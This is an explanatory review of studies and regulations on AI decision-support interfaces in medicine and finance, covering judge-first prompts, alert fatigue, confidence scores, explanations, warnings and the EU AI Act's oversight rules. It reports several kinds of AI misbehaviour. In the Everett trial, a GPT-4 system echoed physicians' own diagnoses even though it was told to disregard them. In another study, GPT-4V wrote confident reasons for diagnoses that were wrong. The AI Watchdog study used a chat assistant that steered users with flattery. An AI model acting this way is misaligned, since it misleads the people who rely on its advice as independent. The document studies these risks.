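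Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared showing physicians AI advice before and after they gave their own answers. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 that usually gave good advice. Twenty-seven could see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using conventional reference sources, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave its own analysis and a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses, with a comment on each.

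| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, seeing the AI first had an advantage of 3.0 percentage points over the other order (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The advantage was 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. Getting a second try at the same case may also explain part of the rise from 75% to 82%.

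In both studies, judging before seeing the AI's advice made no clear difference to final decisions overall. The smaller differences went in opposite directions, which makes sense if judging first weakens the influence of all advice, good or bad. Weaker influence would help in Agudo and colleagues' study, where the AI was wrong in a third of the cases, but hurt in Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians, where the AI alone did better than the physicians alone. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show how well either order protects against a wrong diagnosis. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

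The two studies contradict Buçinca and colleagues less than they may seem to. In Buçinca's study, participants without a forcing step accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 15 of the 76 people (20%) who saw the wrong assessment before judging accepted it.

Asking users to judge first can also bias the AI's advice. The physicians who answered first gave the AI their answers along with the case, and those answers sometimes influenced its analysis even though it was instructed to disregard them. When the researchers later examined 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases where the physician had answered first, but in only 1 of the 29 where the AI had gone first. A physician who sees their own diagnosis on the AI's list may take it for independent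 support when the AI has only repeated it.

It matters if an AI echoes the user's answer, because people welcome agreement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and were more likely to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgements. Designers can prevent the echo by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the user's answer, but they can do little when the user and the AI independently make the same mistake.

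### Asking for a reason or an alternative

Users who have already seen a recommendation can still test it, for example by naming one of its assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

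After a first look at the plan, one group identified an assumption behind at least one of its steps, either by picking from a list or by writing their own. Another group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the group that considered a failed step accepted the most. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked. The raw comparison therefore doesn't show that either exercise reduced over-reliance. People who completed both exercises did no better, although they rated the process as more helpful than the other groups did.

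A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed two patterns in the raw results. In this analysis, looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with only clicking, and faulty plans appeared easier to judge than sound ones. One possible reason is that the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the analysis favours looking for assumptions, but otherwise the exercise may have made feedback less accurate.

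Even a clear result would transfer only partly to medicine and finance. Reviewers of a writing plan can see the source text, can correct the draft later and lose nothing if they miss a fault. A patient may not know which facts a diagnosis depends on, and a retiree may be unable to put money back after withdrawing it. But financial plans depend on some assumptions that customers can check, such as a retirement date, so the exercise is worth testing there.

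Requiring people to write something may add effort without protecting them. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made consumer choices with a chat assistant that used tactics such as flattery to steer them. People who saw no warning followed the steering in 71.7% of their decisions. That fell to 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss, and to 63.0% with a warning they had to answer in writing. With about 30 people in each group, the last figure isn't reliably different from either of the others. Writing a reply may have distracted people from the conversation or led them to justify what they already wanted to do, but the researchers didn't measure either effect. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, also cites work in which forcing steps may have made automation bias worse.

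### Why a prompt on every case becomes a click

A confirmation prompt is easy to add, but users can easily click through it without checking the advice. Agudo and colleagues modelled the screens in their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials who use it confirm or change its assessment, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. About 18% of the prisoners it classified as high risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove over-reliance, since the officials may be right to confirm most low-risk assessments. The participants in the experiments changed most of the wrong assessments they saw, but they had only three or nine cases to judge. Officials who confirm assessments as part of their job may well stop reading them.

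Hospitals have much more experience with such prompts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software interrupts with an alert, which the doctor can follow or override. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 of these alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 6,551 (92.2%). *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% and attributes them partly to alerts with little clinical relevance and poor visual design.

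Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33% of overrides). In another 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If these answers were true, most overrides followed the alert's advice in some form. But choosing a reason can become a habit too, and a doctor in a hurry has an incentive to pick the one that sounds most responsible.

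*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically, including those that could have prevented harm. This is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence.

Suppose a doctor receives 40 results a day, 200 days a year, from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. If every result has a confirmation prompt, 7,920 of the 8,000 prompts are for correct results and need only a click. Now suppose the software can flag a tenth of the results, which together contain half the errors, and prompts the doctor only for those. The catch rates in the table are invented.

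| | Prompt on every case | Prompt on the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per year | 8,000 | 800 |
| Wrong recommendations behind them | 80 | 40 |
| Share the doctor catches | 5% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 4 | 16 |

The doctor catches more errors with selective prompts, even though half of the errors never trigger one. This result depends on how much the doctor's attention falls as prompts become more frequent. If the doctor could catch more than 20% of errors while answering 40 prompts a day, prompting on every case would catch more.

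Doctors do respond to some narrower alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about a group of common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the rate did not change significantly between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had not taken such a drug before but only 40% for those who had, perhaps because they expected patients who had already tolerated the drug to tolerate it again. These alerts also differ from ordinary interaction alerts in their subject and advice, so their narrowness may not be the only reason for the higher acceptance.

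### Saving prompts for the cases that need them

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the final decision. By the earlier formula, if 1% of recommendations are wrong and a check finds 40% of those errors, the check is worth $200 when a mistake would cost $50,000, but only 80 cents when it would cost $200. If a company adds the same prompt to both decisions, customers learn to ignore it when little is at stake and then ignore it when much more is.

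The need for a prompt also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. Someone who moves $5,000 from shares to bonds by mistake can usually move it back the next day, so an "Undo" button may work better than a prompt. A doctor can stop an unnecessary antibiotic but can't undo the removal of a kidney. Prompts belong before the irreversible step, which may come some time after the AI's recommendation.

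Interfaces should prompt users in unusual cases, where the AI adviser is more likely to be wrong, such as when a hospital uses a tool trained on adults to assess a child. Another option is to prompt users only when their first judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. Users can then see why the prompt appeared, which may slow habituation.

When prompts are selective, users may take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is how omission errors happen. If prompts appear only for withdrawals above a fixed limit, such as $10,000, a customer can also take out $45,000 in five withdrawals of $9,000 without seeing one, so the software should add up recent withdrawals.

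### Two example screens

Both screens are illustrations with invented figures, and nobody has tested them. The first is for a 65-year-old customer who has $400,000 in a retirement account and wants to know how much she can withdraw each year. Her savings grow by 3% a year after inflation, and she takes the money at the end of each year.

1. The customer sees her balance and an empty box for the yearly amount she has in mind. She types $22,000. If she had no idea, she could click "I don't know" instead of inventing a number. The software has already calculated its recommendation, so her answer can't influence it.
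2. The recommendation, $33,500 a year, appears beside her own figure. Below it are the assumptions behind it, including that the money has to last until she is 80. She marks each one as right or wrong.
3. She never chose the age of 80. It was the questionnaire's default, and her mother lived to 94. She changes it to 95, and the recommendation falls to $20,400.
4. The final button is labelled "Withdraw $20,400 a year until age 95" instead of "OK".

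If the customer had seen only the first recommendation, she might have been pleased to learn that she could spend $11,500 more than planned. If she had spent it, her savings would have run out at 80. She could still get through the second step by marking every assumption as right without reading it. Leaving the age blank for her to type in would make that harder.

After that, the yearly payments arrive without further prompts. The screen returns only if she changes the yearly amount by more than 10%, or if her extra withdrawals over 12 months exceed $20,000. The service also waits a day before paying those larger withdrawals, and she can cancel during that time. A customer who can't wait, for example because of a burst pipe, can phone an employee to release the money at once.

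The second screen is for a doctor who reads chest X-rays with a detection tool.

1. The doctor sees the X-ray without the tool's marks and clicks "normal", "abnormal" or "unsure". If the tool detects a possible emergency, such as a collapsed lung, its warning appears immediately.
2. The tool's answer appears. If it agrees with the doctor's, the doctor moves on without another click.
3. If they disagree, both answers appear next to the image, with the tool's marks on it. The doctor records what accounts for the disputed area, such as a blood vessel, an old scar or a possible tumour, or orders another test.
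4. A confirmation prompt appears only before a step that could harm the patient, such as taking a tissue sample from the lung.

In the first section's example, a doctor and a tool disagreed on 20 of 100 scans, with the tool right on 15 of them and the doctor on 5. This screen would prompt the doctor only on those 20 scans. They include every scan where the tool was wrong and the doctor's first answer was right, but not the five scans that both got wrong. The two answers also need equal prominence. If the screen kept the doctor's answer by default, it would protect the 5 answers the doctor got right but discourage the doctor from correcting the other 15.

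Another drawback of judging first here is that the doctor has to read every X-ray. AI support cut the reading workload in the Swedish mammography trial, but a hospital that bought a tool for that purpose would lose much of the benefit if it required an independent reading of each image. It would need to show that the errors avoided justified the time.

### Tests in finance

The closest financial test of a forcing step is a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen of how people predict outcomes, including loan defaults, with an algorithm's help. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants decided better when they made a judgement before seeing the algorithm's. But predicting whether a stranger will repay a loan is a lender's task, and borrowers or savers may behave differently when deciding about their own money.

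The Osaka students who forecast share prices also judged first, but this alone gave them little protection against a bad algorithm. Those who had practised and learned their own typical error followed it much less than those who hadn't. Because everyone judged first, the experiment can't show what would have happened if they had seen the algorithm's forecast immediately. It suggests that a first judgement is more useful to people who know how good their judgements are. A new retiree has no earlier retirement decisions from which to learn this.

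Requiring confirmation can reduce the benefit of good advice. In the ten-week investment experiment in the UK, many investors who had to carry out the algorithm's advice themselves never got round to it and lost part of the benefit. A retirement service that makes customers confirm every routine adjustment could cause the same loss.

A test of the retirement screen would therefore need good recommendations as well as bad ones. Researchers could randomly assign customers to the full screen or to a plain one with the recommendation and an "OK" button. Half of each group would get a recommendation based on the right age, and the other half would get one based on the wrong age. If the full screen cut acceptance of the incorrect $33,500 recommendation from 70% to 40% but left acceptance of the correct $20,400 one at 70%, it would have helped people find the mistake. If acceptance of both fell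 to 40%, it would have made people less willing to accept recommendations without helping them tell good ones from bad.

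## Interfaces that show when a recommendation deserves doubt

A doctor who has time to check only 10 of the day's 40 results should check the ones most likely to be wrong. A forcing step makes her think, but it doesn't identify those results. A confidence score is meant to identify them by showing, as a number or a colour, how likely each recommendation is to be right. Designers can also add an explanation, a source link or a warning, or have the software withhold doubtful advice. Any of these can make users reject good advice along with bad.

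### Calibrated and overconfident scores

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the adviser is right, so 80% of the recommendations marked 80% should be right. A hospital can test this by grouping past recommendations by score and calculating the share that were right in each group. The table compares two invented scores for the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 115 are wrong.

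| Score shown | Calibrated: recommendations | Calibrated: wrong | Overconfident: recommendations | Overconfident: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 800 | 60 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 25 |

Suppose a doctor checks every recommendation with a score below 95%. With the calibrated score, she checks 500 recommendations, which include 110 of the 115 errors. With the overconfident score, she checks 200, which include only 55 errors. The other 60 are among the 800 recommendations marked 99%, where she expects about eight errors.

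A calibrated score can also reduce how much good advice she rejects. If she catches 40% of the errors she checks and wrongly overrides 5% of the right answers, she corrects 44 errors and makes about 20 new ones with the calibrated score. If she checked all 1,000 recommendations without a score, she would correct 46 errors and make 44 new ones. With the overconfident score, she corrects 22 and makes about 7.

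The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the actual share of right answers, weighted by group size. Here the overconfident score is off by 6.5 points in the largest group and 10 in the other two, for an error of 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 7.2 points. But a low error doesn't make a score useful. If the software marked all 1,000 recommendations "88.5%", the score would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show the doctor which recommendations to check.

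Calibration also depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate the tool. In the earlier example, a tool moved from a clinic to a screening programme where the disease was rarer, and the share of its flags that were right fell from 50% to 8%. A "50%" label that was accurate in the clinic would be about six times too high in the screening programme.

A typical classifier trained on ten skin diseases divides 100% probability among those ten, so it may give eczema 97% when the patient has an eleventh disease. Confidence scores therefore tend to be unreliable when cases differ from the training data (distribution shift), which is when users most need them. Software can separately measure how closely a case resembles the training data, but that measure can also be wrong.

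### Withholding doubtful advice

Even a carefully prepared confidence score may not be enough to make users doubt an AI tool's recommendations when they should. In a 2023 experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans, once with an AI tool and once without it, at least two weeks apart. The researchers produced the tool's confidence score by sorting its outputs for 2,273 other scans into nine ranges and measuring how often it was right in each. They also showed the clinicians examples of its mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely, especially when confidence was low.

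The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, above the AI's own 91%. With the AI, they corrected about 97% of the errors they had made alone on scans the AI read correctly. But they also gave wrong answers in 24% of the cases that they had read correctly alone and the AI got wrong. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same scan. However, in part of the range where the AI was unsure, clinicians did worse with its advice than without it. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

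The researchers then estimated the effect of hiding the software's advice wherever it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. This "AI suppression" would have prevented 41.7% of the 132 misleading events, or about 55. Across 8,000 readings, that would have raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.1% at most, and by less if hiding advice had also prevented some corrections. The estimate assumes that clinicians without advice would have repeated their earlier unaided answers. It is probably also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same readings to choose what to hide and to estimate the benefit.

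Withholding advice is more harmful for some users than for others. Sports medicine specialists in the experiment were right 96.5% of the time on their own, while clinicians without that training were right 79% of the time. Suppose the AI is right on 85 of 100 doubtful scans. A specialist who would get 95 right alone has little use for its advice, but a less experienced colleague who would get 75 right alone could get ten more right by following it. A hospital might therefore hide the advice on doubtful scans only from specialists.

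The screen also has to explain why the advice is missing. If it is blank, a doctor may assume the AI found nothing wrong and make an omission error. A message such as "No recommendation: this scan is unlike those used to test the tool" would prevent that mistake and give the doctor a reason to look more carefully. Similarly, if a robo-adviser's questionnaire can't describe a farmer's income, it could refer him to a human planner instead of choosing a portfolio for him. The drawback is that his savings might stay in cash until he made the appointment.

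### A traffic light from other language models

A chat assistant's answer doesn't come with a tested confidence score, so Qazi and colleagues used other models to build one for their second trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

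Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, along with a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which physicians had seen the ratings scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

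The difference is encouraging, though the interval includes benefits too small to matter much. The benchmark figure and the traffic light appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a physician can't use a single overall figure to identify which of six recommendations are wrong. A high benchmark score could even mislead physicians if half of the recommendations on the screen contain errors, as they did here.

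The published result combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it is hard to predict the effect in a hospital. A green light might help physicians accept good advice, or the ratings might make them suspicious of all advice. The table shows three ways the 7.6 points could have arisen, and what each would mean if only 2% of recommendations were wrong and physicians reacted the same way.

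| Change when advice is right | Change when advice is wrong | Average in the trial | Average if 2% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | +11.2 | +7.6 | +4.1 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.3 |
| −4.0 | +19.2 | +7.6 | −3.5 |

In the last row, the ratings would protect physicians best from wrong advice but would do more harm than good in practice, because nearly all of the advice would be right. According to Qazi and colleagues' trial registration, the main question was whether the ratings would reduce acceptance of incorrect recommendations. Researchers could answer it much better by scoring the cases with right and wrong advice separately than by using one average.

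The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in use. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. They may find real errors harder to detect, because language models learn from much of the same text. If an outdated treatment guideline appears on thousands of websites, all four models may recommend it.

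Suppose a chat assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. The light turns red for 90% of the errors that the other models don't share, 10% of the errors that they do share, and 50 of the 950 right answers.

| | No shared errors | 30 of the 50 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked red | 45 | 21 |
| Errors marked green | 5 | 29 |
| Share of green answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 3.1% |
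| Share of red answers that are right | 53% | 70% |

A green answer is still safer than the average answer, which is wrong 5% of the time. But a doctor who learned to trust green lights when the models shared no errors would now miss 29 of the 50 errors. She would also have more reason to ignore red lights. A hospital could test for shared errors by running the other models on the assistant's real mistakes and counting how many they mark green.

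### Explanations of skin diagnoses

An explanation might help users decide for themselves whether to doubt a recommendation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. It is the preprint of a paper that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. All participants saw the diagnosis and a confidence score. Some saw only these, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

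In the first experiment, 623 participants with no medical background each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The table shows how much the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
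| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the diagnosis alone, every kind of explanation was associated with a larger gain when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong. Both grew by similar proportions, so the explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it. The extra loss with written explanations was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four designs were not.

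If all errors are equally bad, written explanations can still be the best choice. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer would have beaten the group's average of 75.8%. Ordinary users were therefore rejecting too much good advice, even though wrong advice did them a lot of harm.

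But most of the improvement came from recognizing harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the images showed melanomas, so the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that participants got only about one point better at recognizing those. Missing a melanoma is a worse error than worrying about a harmless mole, because the person may lose the chance of early treatment rather than an afternoon at the doctor's.

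People believed the written explanations partly because of how the researchers produced them. A separate model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images, then wrote reasons for the diagnosis whether or not it was right. When the first model mistook an atypical but harmless mole for a melanoma, for example, GPT-4V presented the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. An explanation that also gave the case against the diagnosis might have had a different effect.

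Participants who saw similar images with the diagnosis lost slightly more accuracy from wrong advice than those who saw only the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest such images for the public because they encourage people to compare, but all three images showed the condition the AI had named. Showing an ordinary mole next to a melanoma would give people a fairer comparison.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

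In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, choosing from hundreds of diseases. The AI advising them was right about 79% of the time. With its help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, whichever explanation they saw.

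In other experiments, wrong advice hurt physicians' performance far more. It lowered radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays by about 40 points, and physicians in the first Pakistani trial also did worse with flawed recommendations. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. In Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind when they look at the AI's.

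A simpler explanation is that the physicians had little accuracy to lose. With a baseline of 11.5%, their accuracy could not have fallen by 40 percentage points after wrong advice. Their own diagnoses were also usually wrong, so comparing the AI's answer with them would not have reliably revealed its mistakes.

The answer format, a ranked list of three diagnoses, may also have helped. With AI help, physicians included the right disease among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases but put it first in only 33%. Many apparently kept their own idea at the top and added the AI's below it. This limited the harm from wrong advice but also gave up much of the AI's help. If they had always put the AI's diagnosis first, they would have been right in about 79% of cases.

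Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied more on the AI than the physicians did. This supports the expertise explanation, but the measure used to compare the groups is flawed. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A student who rejected the AI's wrong answer but gave a different wrong answer would count as deferential, and less knowledgeable people will do that more often. Counting how often people adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would avoid this problem.

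Physicians also deferred more often when they saw the AI's answer before judging for themselves. The increase was largest, at 19 points, with written explanations. A clearer test of expertise would use images that physicians diagnose correctly about 70% of the time without help. If wrong advice still did not reduce their accuracy, expertise would be a much better explanation than it is now.

The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who can tell which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if her first diagnoses are no more accurate.

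### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An earlier experiment shows how an explanation can reveal an AI's mistake without helping the user catch it. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, randomly assigned clinicians in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. The clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in written cases. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

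Jabbour and colleagues found that the standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that harm, even though they marked the wrong parts of the image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that focused on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to notice the mark, work out what it meant and realize that it didn't support the prediction, which perhaps took as long as diagnosing the patient without the model.

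Explanations work better when a user can check them faster than she could solve the problem. In the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, people relied less on a simulated AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. For example, if an AI draws its route to the exit, a user can see where the line goes through a wall. The list of assumptions on the retirement screen in the previous section is also easy to check, because a customer can correct her age without knowing how to calculate a withdrawal.

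Explanations have also helped some specialists in medicine. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless marks, by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI that gave no explanations. Dermatologists may be able to check a named feature, such as an irregular border, at a glance. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. The gain in accuracy is much better evidence that explanations help than the rise in trust is.

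Links to sources can make a chat assistant's answers quicker to check. In the earlier pension example, a check took an hour of the saver's time, valued at $30, and was worth only $20 when the assistant was rarely wrong. If a link opened the relevant paragraph of the pension's rules and she needed only five minutes, the check would cost $2.50. It would then be worth making, provided that she still caught as many errors and didn't reject a right answer because she misread the paragraph.

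Some evidence suggests that links help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. But a link can also make an answer look reliable to someone who never opens it, and a user who opens it may learn only that the source is accurate. In Harrison's test, a page about S corporations could have confirmed their tax advantages, but not that her own circumstances favoured an LLC.

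### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings are much easier to add than tested scores or good explanations. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, using their earlier task, in which people sorted pictures of tissue samples by colour and a simulated AI was wrong on 10 of 60. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows participants' share of errors on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, first with its advice and then without it.

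| Experiment | Message | With AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment gives weak evidence that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the period with AI, and the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Knowing the error rate also didn't seem to be enough to prevent errors. Students who had read nothing estimated it at 22%, the closest of the three groups to the true 17%, but still made the most errors.

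In the second experiment, the general warning cut errors with the AI almost by half. In the third, the same warning made a difference of only three percentage points. With about 80 people in each group, that difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the two results don't really conflict. The warning may help a fair amount or hardly at all. There is clearer evidence that it doesn't eliminate the extra errors, since people in the third experiment who had read it still made eight times as many errors with the AI as people who worked without the AI.

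Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the errors people kept making after the AI was gone. In the third experiment, the unwarned group did significantly worse at that stage than people who had never had AI help, while the warned group did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports their conclusion only weakly, although the second experiment points the same way.

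The warnings did little visible harm in these experiments, since warned people made about as many errors as unwarned people on samples where the AI was right. This is weak evidence about harder tasks, because most people could sort the samples without help, and those who rejected correct advice could still find the right answer by looking. A patient who rejects a correct answer about chest pain may have nothing to replace it with. Vicente and Matute also cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

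Chat assistants usually display a much weaker form of the general warning. ChatGPT, for example, has long shown a line of small print saying that it can make mistakes. Participants in the experiments read their warning on a separate screen, just before a task of about 14 minutes. A regular user of a chat assistant sees the same line next to every answer for months and is likely to stop noticing it. Even if she reads it, it gives her no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The experiments therefore probably overestimate the effect of such a disclaimer.

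A more useful message would concern the particular answer. Xu told his department, Columbia DBMI, that a good health AI should sometimes be able to say "You should not rely heavily on this answer". The message would help most if it also gave the reason. If someone has typed only "I feel dizzy" and been advised to rest, the message could be "This advice assumes that you have no numbness or weakness. If you do, call an ambulance." The user can check that in seconds and, if the assumption is right, has no reason to reject the advice. But if the assistant added a dozen such conditions to every answer, people would soon skip them.

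## Rules on human review and tests of whether users still check

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to add forcing steps, confidence scores or warnings. Lawmakers and regulators have focused on making sure that someone can review an AI adviser's output, and very few rules cover whether that review takes place.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the companies that build these systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely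 on the system automatically or too much.

A provider therefore has to build a way to override the system, but Article 14 does not require a forcing step, a calibrated score or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might argue that a "Change" button and a page in the manual are enough. Awareness is also a weak requirement, since a general warning did not eliminate the extra errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

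The article is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Except in some police and border uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no equivalent rule applies to doctors or lenders.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The provider has to make automation bias known, but a deployer such as a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" arguably includes enough time, but Article 26 doesn't mention time.

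The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later. The regulation postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they were postponed because the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were not ready. Those standards could still make "remain aware" something a provider has to demonstrate.

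The 2028 date applies to medical devices. An AI device is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The law usually requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most of the diagnostic tools in the earlier experiments would be high-risk. Annex III also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk.

In finance, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Investment advice isn't on the list, so an ordinary robo-adviser is probably not high-risk. Even for credit scoring, the human overseer required by Article 14 works for the lender, so the requirement doesn't help a borrower judge whether to take the loan.

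### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the possibility of review helps determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing it.
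4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

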